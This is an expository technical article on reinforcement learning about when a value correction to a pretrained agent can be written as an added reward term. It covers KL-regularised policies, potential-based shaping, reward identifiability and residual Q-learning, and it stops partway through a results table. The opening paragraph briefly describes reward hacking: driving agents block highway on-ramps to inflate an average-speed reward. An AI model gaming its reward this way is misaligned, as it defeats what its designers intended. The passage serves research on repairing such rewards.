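# When Can Value Corrections to a Pretrained Agent Be Expressed as Additive Reward Terms?

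## What does it mean to correct an agent by adding a term to its reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward. The designer chooses the reward to approximate what people want from the agent, but the approximation is often slightly wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a driving system whose designer rewards high average speed as a measure of smooth traffic. The vehicles can score well by blocking the on-ramps to the highway, which keeps merging cars from slowing the rest.

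A designer who discovers this can either replace the reward or keep it and add something, such as a penalty for every second a car stands on a ramp. The reward before the repair is the base reward, the added part is the correction term (also called a "residual" or "add-on reward" in papers), and their sum is the corrected reward. Such a repair is always possible in one narrow sense, but whether it helps depends on what an agent does with a sum of rewards.

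### A decision process with two rooms

Most work on reinforcement learning describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Similarly, a Markov reward, $r(s,a,s')$, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

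A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the policy of the agent before correction is the base policy. One run of the agent yields a string of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps late counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discount, which causes no trouble when every run ends.

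The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. The Bellman equation expresses it recursively as the expected reward for that step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. If the agent acts optimally from then on, the value of the next state is the highest action value available there.

A small example illustrates all of this. An agent chooses between two rooms, A and B, and receives no reward for the choice. It then takes exactly one prize from the room it chose, and the run ends. Rewards are not discounted.

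| Room | Prize | Base reward | Correction term | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | yellow | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| B | far green | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | far red | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the base reward, room A is worth 1 and room B is worth 0.9, so the base agent enters A and takes green. Under the corrected reward, nothing in A is worth more than 1, while yellow in B is worth 1.5. The correction therefore has to change which door the agent chooses as well as which prize, even though both rewards are zero at the door.

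### Maximising agents and entropy-regularised agents

A pure maximiser always takes the action with the highest value. If room A scores a tenth of a point higher than room B on the base reward, the agent enters A on every run. It would do the same if the gap were a thousand points, so an observer can tell which action has the highest value but not by how much.

An entropy-regularised agent earns a bonus for randomness in its choices on top of the reward. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm this way in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. The bonus at each step is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out its action probabilities are, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, the temperature. The best policy gives every action some probability, in proportion to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the agent approaches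 the plain maximiser. In room A, on the base reward and at temperature 1, it takes green 73 per cent of the time and red 27 per cent. At temperature 0.25, it takes green 98 per cent of the time.

For corrections, a more general version of the bonus is more useful. This is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the new policy's probabilities away from those of a reference policy. For a single decision the agent maximises

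$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

over all sets of probabilities that sum to 1. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the answer. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(a)$ and set the result to zero:

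$$r(a) - \alpha\left(\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for the logarithm gives $\log \pi(a) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) + r(a)/\alpha + c$, where $c$ is the same for every action. Hence

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, \exp\!\big(r(a)/\alpha\big).$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward / $\alpha$), where $\alpha$ is the temperature. Dymetman (2026) derives this without calculus in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\alpha$ times its KL divergence from this one, so the solution is unique. If the reference policy is uniform, the KL penalty reduces to the entropy bonus. Dymetman traces the formula through control theory in the 2000s and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

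Room A illustrates the formula. The reference is the base policy at temperature 1, which chooses green 73% of the time and red 27%. The agent maximises only the correction term, which gives 0 for green and 1 for red, with a penalty for leaving the reference, at the same temperature. Green keeps its weight of 0.73, and red's weight becomes 0.27 times $e$, which is also 0.73. The new policy therefore splits evenly, as it should, because the corrected reward is 1 for either prize. The base reward can be left out because the penalty for leaving the base policy takes its place. However, if the reference never takes some action, the new policy won't either, however large the reward, so the policy of a plain maximiser makes a poor reference.

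Over several steps, the same form holds with the action value in place of the reward. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) write the optimal policy as the reference policy times $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, normalised in each state. This $Q$ includes future penalties, and it values the next state by a soft maximum over its actions, $\alpha \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s) \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, rather than by the largest $Q$, as ordinary maximisation would. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, starts from the same objective.

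### An identity and what it leaves open

Suppose the designer knows which reward the agent ought to have had. Then

$$r_{\text{target}} = r_{\text{base}} + (r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{base}}),$$

and the part in brackets is a correction term. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose method learns such a term from human preferences, introduce the identity with the words "without loss of generality". They are right to. But the identity is bookkeeping, and a designer with a faulty agent usually lacks at least one of the things it takes for granted.

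An additive correction is the target reward minus the base reward, so it requires a target reward to exist. Some preferences about what an agent should do match no Markov reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves exactly which preferences match one. Preferences over histories must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility and one further axiom about time. Under that axiom, putting a given step in front of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also finds that an additive reward suffices only under an extra axiom of additivity. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no Markov reward can express some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms for deciding whether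 one can express a given task.

The subtraction also needs the base reward, on a definite scale. Sometimes the designer has only a policy, which is the case *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) addresses. In the two rooms, if every base reward is multiplied by a positive number $k$, the base agent still takes green in A, so watching it would not reveal the change. But if the correction term is then added at its original size, yellow is the best prize only while $k$ lies between one third and 3. Above 3 the agent stays with green, and below one third it goes to A for red.

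An observer can learn more about the reward from an entropy-regularised agent, because the agent's odds of choosing each action depend on the gaps between action values. But those odds determine only the reward divided by the temperature. If someone takes the base policy of room A, formed at temperature 1, and applies the correction at temperature 0.5, the agent will pick red 73 per cent of the time when it should pick it half the time. Even an observer who knows the temperature cannot recover the whole reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that such a policy determines the reward only up to two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. The other redistributes reward among the possible next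 states of an action without changing that action's expected reward.

Moving reward around in this way is harmless until the environment changes. If an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, a reward of +1 in one and −1 in the other has the same expected value as a reward of 0 in both. If the probability of the +1 state then rises to 90%, the expected reward becomes 0.8 under the first scheme and stays at 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can have any expected value for actions whose consequences differ in the new environment. Their result relies on rewards that depend on the next state, which are common but optional. A correction term learned from behaviour can have the same problem. The term can also fail when the base reward changes. It equals the target minus the old base reward, so adding it to a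 new base reward gives a sum that misses the target by the difference between the two bases.

Much of the practical case for repairing a reward depends on the correction being simpler than a new reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that changes on a few transitions may be enough. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) retells the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A correction to that wish could be a short list of exceptions (food, water, his daughter). But where the base reward is wrong nearly everywhere, the correction must cancel it and then supply the replacement, which is probably more to specify than the replacement alone.

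All of this assumes that the agent maximises a reward. "Base reward" can mean either the reward the designer used in training or the reward that the trained agent's behaviour would maximise, and these may differ. *Reward is not the optimization target* discusses agents trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned reward. It reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that earns a lot of reward and would also reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent could do well throughout training without having that preference. Adding a term to its training reward changes what further training reinforces, but how its behaviour then changes is an empirical question that can't be answered with algebra.

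### Rewards, values and policies

"Additive" can mean that rewards add, that values add, or that policies add. The weakest claim is that rewards add, meaning that the agent receives the base reward plus the correction term at each step. The identity guarantees this whenever a target reward exists. Values add if, from each state and action, the best achievable return on the corrected reward equals the best achievable return on the base reward plus the best achievable return on the correction. Policies add if the logarithms of their action probabilities add. In practice, one multiplies the probabilities that the two separate policies give to each action and rescales the products to sum to 1.

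When only one decision is left, the three claims agree. The value of an action is then just its reward, so values add because rewards do, as *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes for problems with a one-step horizon. The log-probability is the reward divided by the temperature, plus a constant, so log-probabilities add too. For example, if an agent is already in room B and the temperature is 1, training on the base reward alone makes it pick yellow 38 per cent of the time, and so does training on the correction term alone. Multiplying the two policies' probabilities and rescaling gives yellow 48 per cent, the same as training on the corrected reward. Averaging the two policies leaves yellow at 38 per cent.

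Roboticists also use "residual" for a correction added to an agent's actions rather than to its reward. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), a person nudges a robot arm with a hand controller, and the system learns adjustments that it adds to the arm's joint commands.

The agreement can fail when the agent has more than one decision to make. For any fixed policy, expected returns still add, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Optimal values may not add, because each reward can have a different best policy. Suppose an agent can take only one prize from a room, and the best prize under the base reward is not the best under the correction term. Adding the two optimal values counts both prizes, so the total is too high. For entropy-regularised agents, *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when the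 combined reward is a weighted average of several rewards, the same average of their separate optimal values is never less than the true optimal value. Adamczyk and colleagues found that the values add exactly if one computes the correction's value for an agent whose KL penalty is for leaving the base policy, rather than the reference policy that the base agent started from.

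## Is there always an added term that produces the corrected behaviour?

For an entropy-regularised agent in a fixed environment, an added term that produces the corrected behaviour always exists, provided the corrected policy gives every action some probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, while studying how to infer an agent's reward from its actions. For any such policy, they constructed a reward that makes it optimal. Infinitely many rewards do this, and most of the difficulty with correction terms comes from having to choose among them.

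### The log-ratio term

Adamczyk and colleagues restate the result for an agent that pays a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy. If the reference is the base policy, the reward is a correction term:

$$c(s,a,s') = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)} + v(s) - \gamma v(s').$$

The logarithm compares the new probability of an action with the old one. It is positive for actions that should become more likely, negative for actions that should become less likely, and zero where nothing changes. The temperature $\alpha$ converts this into units of reward, since an agent with a higher temperature needs a larger reward to change its odds by the same amount. The function $v$ assigns a number to each state, and the designer can choose any such function. Each step adds $v$ of the state the agent leaves to its reward and subtracts the discounted $v$ of the state it enters,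 which has no effect on its choices.

The same term works if the designer adds it to the base reward and leaves the agent with its original reference. To check this, set $v$ to zero. Before the correction, the base policy is

$$\pi_{\text{base}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp\big((Q - V)/\alpha\big),$$

where $V$ is the soft maximum of the action values in that state. Suppose for the moment that the correction leaves every $V$ where it was. Each action value then rises by $\alpha$ times its log-ratio, which multiplies the weight on that action by $\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{base}}$ and turns the base policy into the new one. The new weights sum to 1, so the soft maximum is still $V$ and the supposition was correct.

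A one-step case at temperature 1 shows how much freedom $v$ gives. An agent chooses among three answers, and the designer wants different proportions.

| Answer | Base probability | Target probability | Log-ratio | Same term, shifted by ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −1.79 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 |

The log-ratio is negative for the first answer and positive for the other two. Subtracting ln 2 from all three entries doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and it leaves a single penalty of ln 6, about 1.79, on the first answer. This penalty divides the first answer's weight of 0.6 by six, so the weights become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the second answer's probability doubles even though it received no reward.

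One penalty is enough here only because the target keeps the second answer three times as likely as the third. If the target were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the designer would need a penalty of ln 5 on the first answer and a bonus of ln 1.8 on the third. The required penalty also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0.5, a penalty of ln 6 divides the first answer's weight by 36 instead of 6, and the probabilities become 0.04, 0.72 and 0.24. Much of language model fine-tuning relies on the same arithmetic.

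No correction term can make the agent take an action that the reference policy never takes, because the KL divergence is infinite for any policy that gives such an action positive probability, and no finite reward can offset that. A designer who has to start from a plain maximiser's policy can get around this by first mixing in some randomness. An action that starts with a probability of one in a thousand needs a bonus of about 6.9 at temperature 1 to reach a probability of one half.

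Removing an action completely is also impossible, but this matters less in practice. A penalty of about 7.3 lowers the probability of the first answer from 0.6 to one in a thousand, and a penalty of about 14.2 lowers it to one in a million. Each further tenfold reduction requires another 2.3.

For a plain maximiser, by contrast, an added term can produce some corrected behaviours but not others. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any deterministic policy that does not change over time is optimal under some Markov reward (though often no Markov reward matches a given ordering over many policies). For example, the reward can be 1 for the desired action in each state and 0 for every other action, and the correction term is this reward minus the base reward. But no added term can make a plain maximiser choose the three answers in the proportions 0.2,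 0.6 and 0.2. All three answers would have to tie, and the agent would then have no reason to choose those proportions over any others.

### Potential-based shaping

The $v$ part of the formula was familiar long before 2021. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, were interested in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards during training to help it learn. They wanted to know which extra rewards leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer was a difference of potentials,

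$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number. This is the $v$ part with the sign reversed.

Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, because its terms mostly cancel. Over a run of $T$ steps, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with matching discounts. Only the terms for the first and last states remain, so the return changes by $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent has no control over where it starts, so $\Phi(s_0)$ does not affect its choice of policy. The term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ vanishes if the run goes on forever with a discount below 1 and a bounded potential, or if the run ends in a state whose potential is zero.

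In the two rooms of the earlier example, a potential of 5 on room A adds 5 to the agent's reward when it enters and subtracts 5 when it picks a prize, so green is still worth 1. If the designer forgot to subtract the 5, the agent would choose A whatever was in it. Similarly, a bonus for each step towards a goal can lead an agent to walk in circles to keep collecting it, unless steps away from the goal carry an equal penalty. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that were not differences of potentials.

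A potential term is therefore sufficient for unchanged behaviour in every environment. Whether it is necessary depends on the type of agent and on how many environments the designer has in mind. For plain maximisers, Ng and colleagues proved that it is necessary if the designer assumes nothing about the dynamics (the probabilities of the next state after each action). Any other added term changes the optimal policy in some environment for some base reward.

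Designers usually know something about the dynamics, however. In an example from *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), the designer knows that an agent on a grid moves only between neighbouring squares, but not where the walls are. The paper proves that potential terms are still the only safe ones under such partial knowledge. The proof assumes, roughly, that whenever two different next states are possible, some environment consistent with the designer's knowledge lets the agent choose between them.

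With only one environment and one base reward, many terms other than potential terms also leave a plain maximiser's behaviour unchanged. For example, a penalty of 100 on the far red prize in room B doesn't change what the base agent does, because it never goes there. This penalty isn't a potential term, because a potential on room B would shift all the prizes in B equally.

That penalty would immediately change how an entropy-regularised agent behaves. Once in room B, at temperature 1, the agent takes far red 18 per cent of the time on the base reward, and the penalty would cut this to almost zero. Any difference in value changes the agent's odds of choosing an action, so the necessity result for such agents holds even in a single fixed environment. Adamczyk and colleagues combine the formula from Cao and colleagues with their own result on changed rewards to show that a potential term is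 both sufficient and necessary.

The necessity half is slightly too strong as they word it, because it holds only for rewards that depend on just the state and the action. If the reward also depends on the next state, the redistribution that Skalse and colleagues described also leaves behaviour unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterisation from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets, including continuous ones.

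Cao and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why some freedom in the reward must remain. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward on states and actions consists of $nk$ numbers. A policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state, and these are the values of $v$.

A designer who wants a unique correction can fix $v$ by convention. Jenner and colleagues show that every reward on a finite set of transitions splits in exactly one way into a potential term and a remainder whose discounted inflow and outflow balance at each state. Among all rewards that differ only by potential terms, the remainder is the smallest by a weighted sum of squares. It is useful for measuring how far apart two rewards are, but it is not always the easiest version for a person to check. If the rewards for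 all three answers in the example may shift by the same amount, the version with the smallest sum of squares is −1.19, 0.60 and 0.60. The single penalty of 1.79 is larger by that measure but simpler to read.

A potential can also make a correction quicker to learn. In an experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach one bottom corner of a maze then had to reach the other. They used the old task's state values as the potential for the new task. The potential did not change the final policy, but it made the computation converge in fewer iterations, and the reduction was greater in larger mazes.

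### The scale of the base reward

The example of the two rooms showed that a plain maximiser's behaviour does not determine the scale of its reward, so a correction term can be the wrong size and fail. The table shows the case where every base reward is ten times larger but the base agent behaves the same way.

| Room | Prize | Original base + correction | Base × 10 + same correction |
|---|---|---|---|
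| A | green | 1 | 10 |
| A | red | 1 | 1 |
| B | yellow | 1.5 | 8.25 |
| B | far green | 0.9 | 9 |
| B | far red | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The corrected agent now stays with green in A, at 10 against 8.25, instead of going to B for yellow, and yellow is no longer the best prize in B. The correction had the right shape but was too small to have any effect. Multiplying it by ten as well makes the agent choose yellow again, at 15.

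An entropy-regularised agent poses the same problem if its temperature is unknown. In room A, an agent with rewards ten times larger and a temperature of 10 behaves exactly like the original agent at temperature 1. If both agents get an added reward of 1 for red, the original agent chooses red and green equally often, but the other agent still chooses green 71 per cent of the time.

The factor $\alpha$ in the log-ratio formula makes this adjustment. Developers can usually look up the temperature of a trained agent, but for a person demonstrating a task it is a modelling assumption. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) assume a known temperature for their main results, and show that a wrong temperature adds an error proportional to how far the expert then is from optimal.

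### When the dynamics change

A delivery robot turns left or right at a junction with equal chance. The floor of the left corridor is wet, and the designer wants the robot to go left only one time in five. At temperature 1, a penalty of ln 4 (about 1.39) for entering a wet corridor achieves this. A penalty of ln 4 for the action "turn left", which is what the log-ratio formula gives after a constant shift, has the same effect. Watching the robot at this junction therefore cannot show which penalty it was given.

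Then the left corridor dries and someone spills water in the right one. With the penalty for wet corridors, the robot now goes left four times in five, as it should, but with the penalty for turning left, it still goes right into the water four times in five.

Cao and colleagues trace the difficulty to the action value, which combines an action's immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to. A policy reveals differences between action values, so a term derived from a policy reflects the consequences that actions had in the old environment and becomes outdated if those consequences change.

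The potential part can cause a related problem, depending on how the designer records the term. A potential term cancels in any environment if it is evaluated on the state the agent actually reaches. But a reward that depends only on state and action has to store the average of $v(s')$ over the old dynamics, and that average cancels only under those dynamics. Recording rewards on next states avoids this but brings back the problem of redistributed reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that problem rules out any guarantee of transfer.

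*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme case with two states, in which the expert receives 1 for each step in one state and nothing in the other. In the environment where the expert is observed, actions don't affect the next state, so the expert acts at random. The opposite reward, which penalises the good state, fits this behaviour perfectly. An agent trained on that reward heads for the wrong state in a new environment where actions do affect the next state.

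One remedy is to observe behaviour under the same reward in more than one environment. Some changes to the reward can't be detected from behaviour in a single environment, but with two environments, a change goes undetected only if it is undetectable in both. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments usually suffice to determine the reward up to a constant, if their dynamics or discount rates differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for any number of experts who share a reward and face different dynamics.

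These results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that with finite data the two environments must differ substantially, because a small difference between them magnifies small errors in the estimated policies. In the two-state example, they added a second environment in which one action had a very slight effect. The pair passed the earlier test for identifying the reward, yet the opposite reward still fitted both experts almost perfectly.

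They measure the difference by the angle between the reward changes that can't be detected in one environment and those that can't be detected in the other. Their bound on the loss after transfer shrinks as this angle grows. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent off course, with one expert facing a north wind and another an east wind. As the wind got stronger, the two environments differed more and the learned reward worked better under a south wind. Their guarantees are for the worst case, and they acknowledge that the constants tend to be large. They also proved that a reward learned in a single environment works approximately in environments close enough to it, which may be all a designer needs after a small change.

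Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to request demonstrations. Their method first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one that should reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Some parts of the reward may stay hidden in all the available environments.

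For a correction term, this means comparing base and target behaviour in each environment. The base behaviour must be what the base reward would produce in that environment, so copying a policy trained in the first environment into the second is not enough.

Another remedy is to restrict what the correction may depend on. If the designer allows only penalties on states, a penalty on turning left is ruled out and a penalty on the wet floor is the natural candidate. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which observers can identify rewards that don't depend on the action. But under this restriction, a term that produces the corrected behaviour is no longer guaranteed to exist. A reward on states has only $n$ values to set, and with three or more actions these can't in general match the $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities of an arbitrary target policy.

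A designer who knows both the old and the new dynamics can also keep the corrected policy exactly as it was. Adamczyk and colleagues give the term to add for this, in the case of rewards on states and actions:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[V(s')] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[V(s')],$$

where $V$ is the agent's state value under the old dynamics. It cancels the effect of the new dynamics on every action value, so the same policy remains optimal. That is useful when the policy itself is what the designer wants to preserve. At the junction it would keep sending the robot to the right, because the term preserves the old choice of corridor rather than the reason for it.

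## Can the term be added when the original reward is unknown?

A designer can add a correction term without knowing the base reward if the base policy is optimal for that reward plus an entropy bonus. The calculation then needs only the policy's action probabilities and the scale of the base reward, which the probabilities don't reveal. This is most useful for agents that learned by imitation, because they have no written reward. For example, a company whose driving program copies recordings of human drivers has no existing reward to which it could add a preference for the right-hand lane.

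The company could first infer the drivers' reward from their behaviour, then add the new term and train on the sum. But methods for inferring a reward usually have to fit a policy at the same time, and Li and colleagues note that they can perform worse than plain imitation. Their method, residual Q-learning, skips the inference. Residual policy learning, the approach of *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025), is different because it adds to the base policy's actions rather than to its reward.

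### How the base reward cancels

The derivation starts from a base agent with an entropy bonus at temperature $\alpha$. Its action probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q_{\text{base}}/\alpha)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$Q_{\text{base}}(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a|s) + V_{\text{base}}(s),$$

where $V_{\text{base}}(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q_{\text{base}}(s,a)/\alpha)$ is the soft maximum of the action values in that state. The designer can read the first term off the policy. The second is unknown, but it is the same for every action.

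By the Bellman equation, the base action value is the base reward plus the discounted soft maximum at the next state. Rearranged, this is

$$r_{\text{base}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{base}}(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{base}}(s')].$$

The corrected agent should maximise $w\,r_{\text{base}} + c$, where $c$ is the correction term and $w$ is the weight on the base reward. Its temperature $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ may differ from the old one. Its action value satisfies

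$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = w\,r_{\text{base}}(s,a) + c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{new}}(s')].$$

Residual Q-learning keeps track only of the difference $Q_R = Q_{\text{new}} - w\,Q_{\text{base}}$. Subtracting $w\,Q_{\text{base}}$ from both sides and substituting for the base reward leaves

$$Q_R(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{new}}(s') - w V_{\text{base}}(s')].$$

The base reward has gone, but the unknown $V_{\text{base}}$ is still there. It also appears inside $V_{\text{new}}$, which is a soft maximum over $Q_R + w\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}} + wV_{\text{base}}$. Since $V_{\text{base}}(s')$ doesn't depend on the action, it comes out of the soft maximum as a plain $+wV_{\text{base}}(s')$ and cancels the term that was subtracted. The result is

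$$Q_R(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha_{\text{new}} \log \sum_{a'} \exp\Big(\tfrac{Q_R(s',a') + w\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a'|s')}{\alpha_{\text{new}}}\Big)\Big],$$

and the corrected policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{Q_R(s,a) + w\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)}{\alpha_{\text{new}}}\Big).$$

If $w = 1$ and the temperatures are equal, the new probability is simply proportional to the old probability times $\exp(Q_R/\alpha)$.

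We can apply the method to the two rooms, where the agent chooses a door and then takes one prize. The table uses a temperature of 0.25 and $w = 1$. Each option's weight is its base probability times $\exp(Q_R/0.25)$, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 at each decision gives the new probabilities.

| Choice | Base probability | $Q_R$ | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: green | 0.982 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.500 |
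| A: red | 0.018 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.500 |
| B: yellow | 0.348 | 0.75 | 6.99 | 0.846 |
| B: far green | 0.634 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.077 |
| B: far red | 0.017 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.077 |
| Door A | 0.491 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.186 |
| Door B | 0.509 | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.814 |

The calculation works backwards from the prizes and never uses their base rewards. A prize ends the run, so its residual value is its correction term. The weights in room B add up to 8.26, so door B has a residual value of 0.25 × ln 8.26, or 0.53. The same calculation gives door A a residual value of 0.17. The base agent enters B about half the time. The corrected agent enters it 81 per cent of the time, exactly as often as if it had been trained on the corrected reward.

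When a problem has too many states to list, a neural network estimates $Q_R$. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards the sum of that step's correction term and the discounted soft maximum at the next state. Li and colleagues built versions for discrete and for continuous actions by changing a few lines of standard algorithms.

### Adding the value of the correction

Adamczyk and colleagues had proved essentially the same result about half a year earlier, for a different purpose. They assumed an agent that had already solved one task and wanted to reuse its solution on a second task with a different reward. With $c$ as the difference between the two rewards, they define a corrective value $K$ by

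$$K(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[c(s,a,s') + \gamma \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{base}}(a'|s') \exp\big(K(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

This is the ordinary equation for an agent that receives only the correction term as reward, with a KL penalty for leaving the base policy. The theorem gives the new action value as $Q_{\text{base}} + K$. State values add in the same way, and this correction-only agent's optimal policy is also optimal for the corrected reward. In the example, the base agent's value for room B is 1.01, including the entropy bonus, and the correction adds 0.53, for a corrected value of 1.54.

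With $w = 1$ and equal temperatures, $K$ and $Q_R$ are the same function. The theorem allows any reference policy for the original agent and a correction that depends on the next state. Residual Q-learning lets the designer change the weight and the temperature.

Adamczyk and colleagues also show that an agent can learn $K$ from experience stored during the original training, once someone relabels each step with the correction term. A robot could then learn $K$ without trying out the new behaviour. But the stored data would have to include the situations the correction applies to.

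### Using log-probabilities as the base reward

The correction term can also be part of an ordinary sum of rewards, with the base policy's log-probability in place of the missing base reward. Adding $w\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)$ to both sides of the equation for $Q_R$ turns it into the standard equation for an entropy-regularised agent with the reward

$$c(s,a) + w\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a|s).$$

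Any algorithm for such agents can then, in principle, do the rest.

The log-probability works as a substitute because it differs from the base reward only by a shaping term. Combining the first two equations of the derivation gives

$$\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a|s) = r_{\text{base}}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{base}}(s')] - V_{\text{base}}(s).$$

The last two terms are potential-based shaping with $V_{\text{base}}$ as the potential, so they leave optimal behaviour unchanged. In the original environment, the log-probability therefore leads to the same behaviour as the true base reward, with or without a correction added to both, although the two rewards differ.

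### What the base policy has to be like

The cancellation is exact only if the base policy is the entropy-regularised optimum for some base reward. The method treats a flawed policy's mistakes as preferences, so the corrected agent will tend to preserve them.

The policy must also be less likely to make worse mistakes. Suppose an agent takes its favourite of three actions 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. One is slightly slow and the other causes a crash, but each has a probability of 5 per cent. At temperature 1, the formula scores both 2.9 points below the favourite. If the crash saves fuel and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for saving fuel, the crash becomes the most likely action.

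The base reward cancels, but its scale does not. The weight and the old temperature appear only as the product $w\alpha$, so Li and colleagues tune the product as a single number. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the temperature, but still has to decide how much the old task should count against the new one. That requires some other way of telling whether the agent still does its old job, such as its success rate.

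As before, the base policy must give nonzero probability to every action the corrected agent might need. Its probabilities must also be sensible in the states the corrected agent will visit, including any the base agent rarely saw. Li and colleagues regard this as a main limitation of their method and suggest training base policies on more diverse behaviour.

The dynamics and the discount must also stay the same. If either changes, the log-probability goes out of date, like the delivery robot's penalty for turning left.

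Finally, the designer has to know the correction term. *MEReQ* (2024) drops this requirement and infers the term from a person's interventions.

### Tests on driving and control tasks

Li and colleagues tested residual Q-learning on four simulated tasks. In each, they trained a base policy on one reward, hid that reward from the method and added a second objective. They also retrained an agent on both rewards for comparison.

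| Task | Measure of the added objective | Base policy | Corrected | Retrained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Average distance from the centre | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
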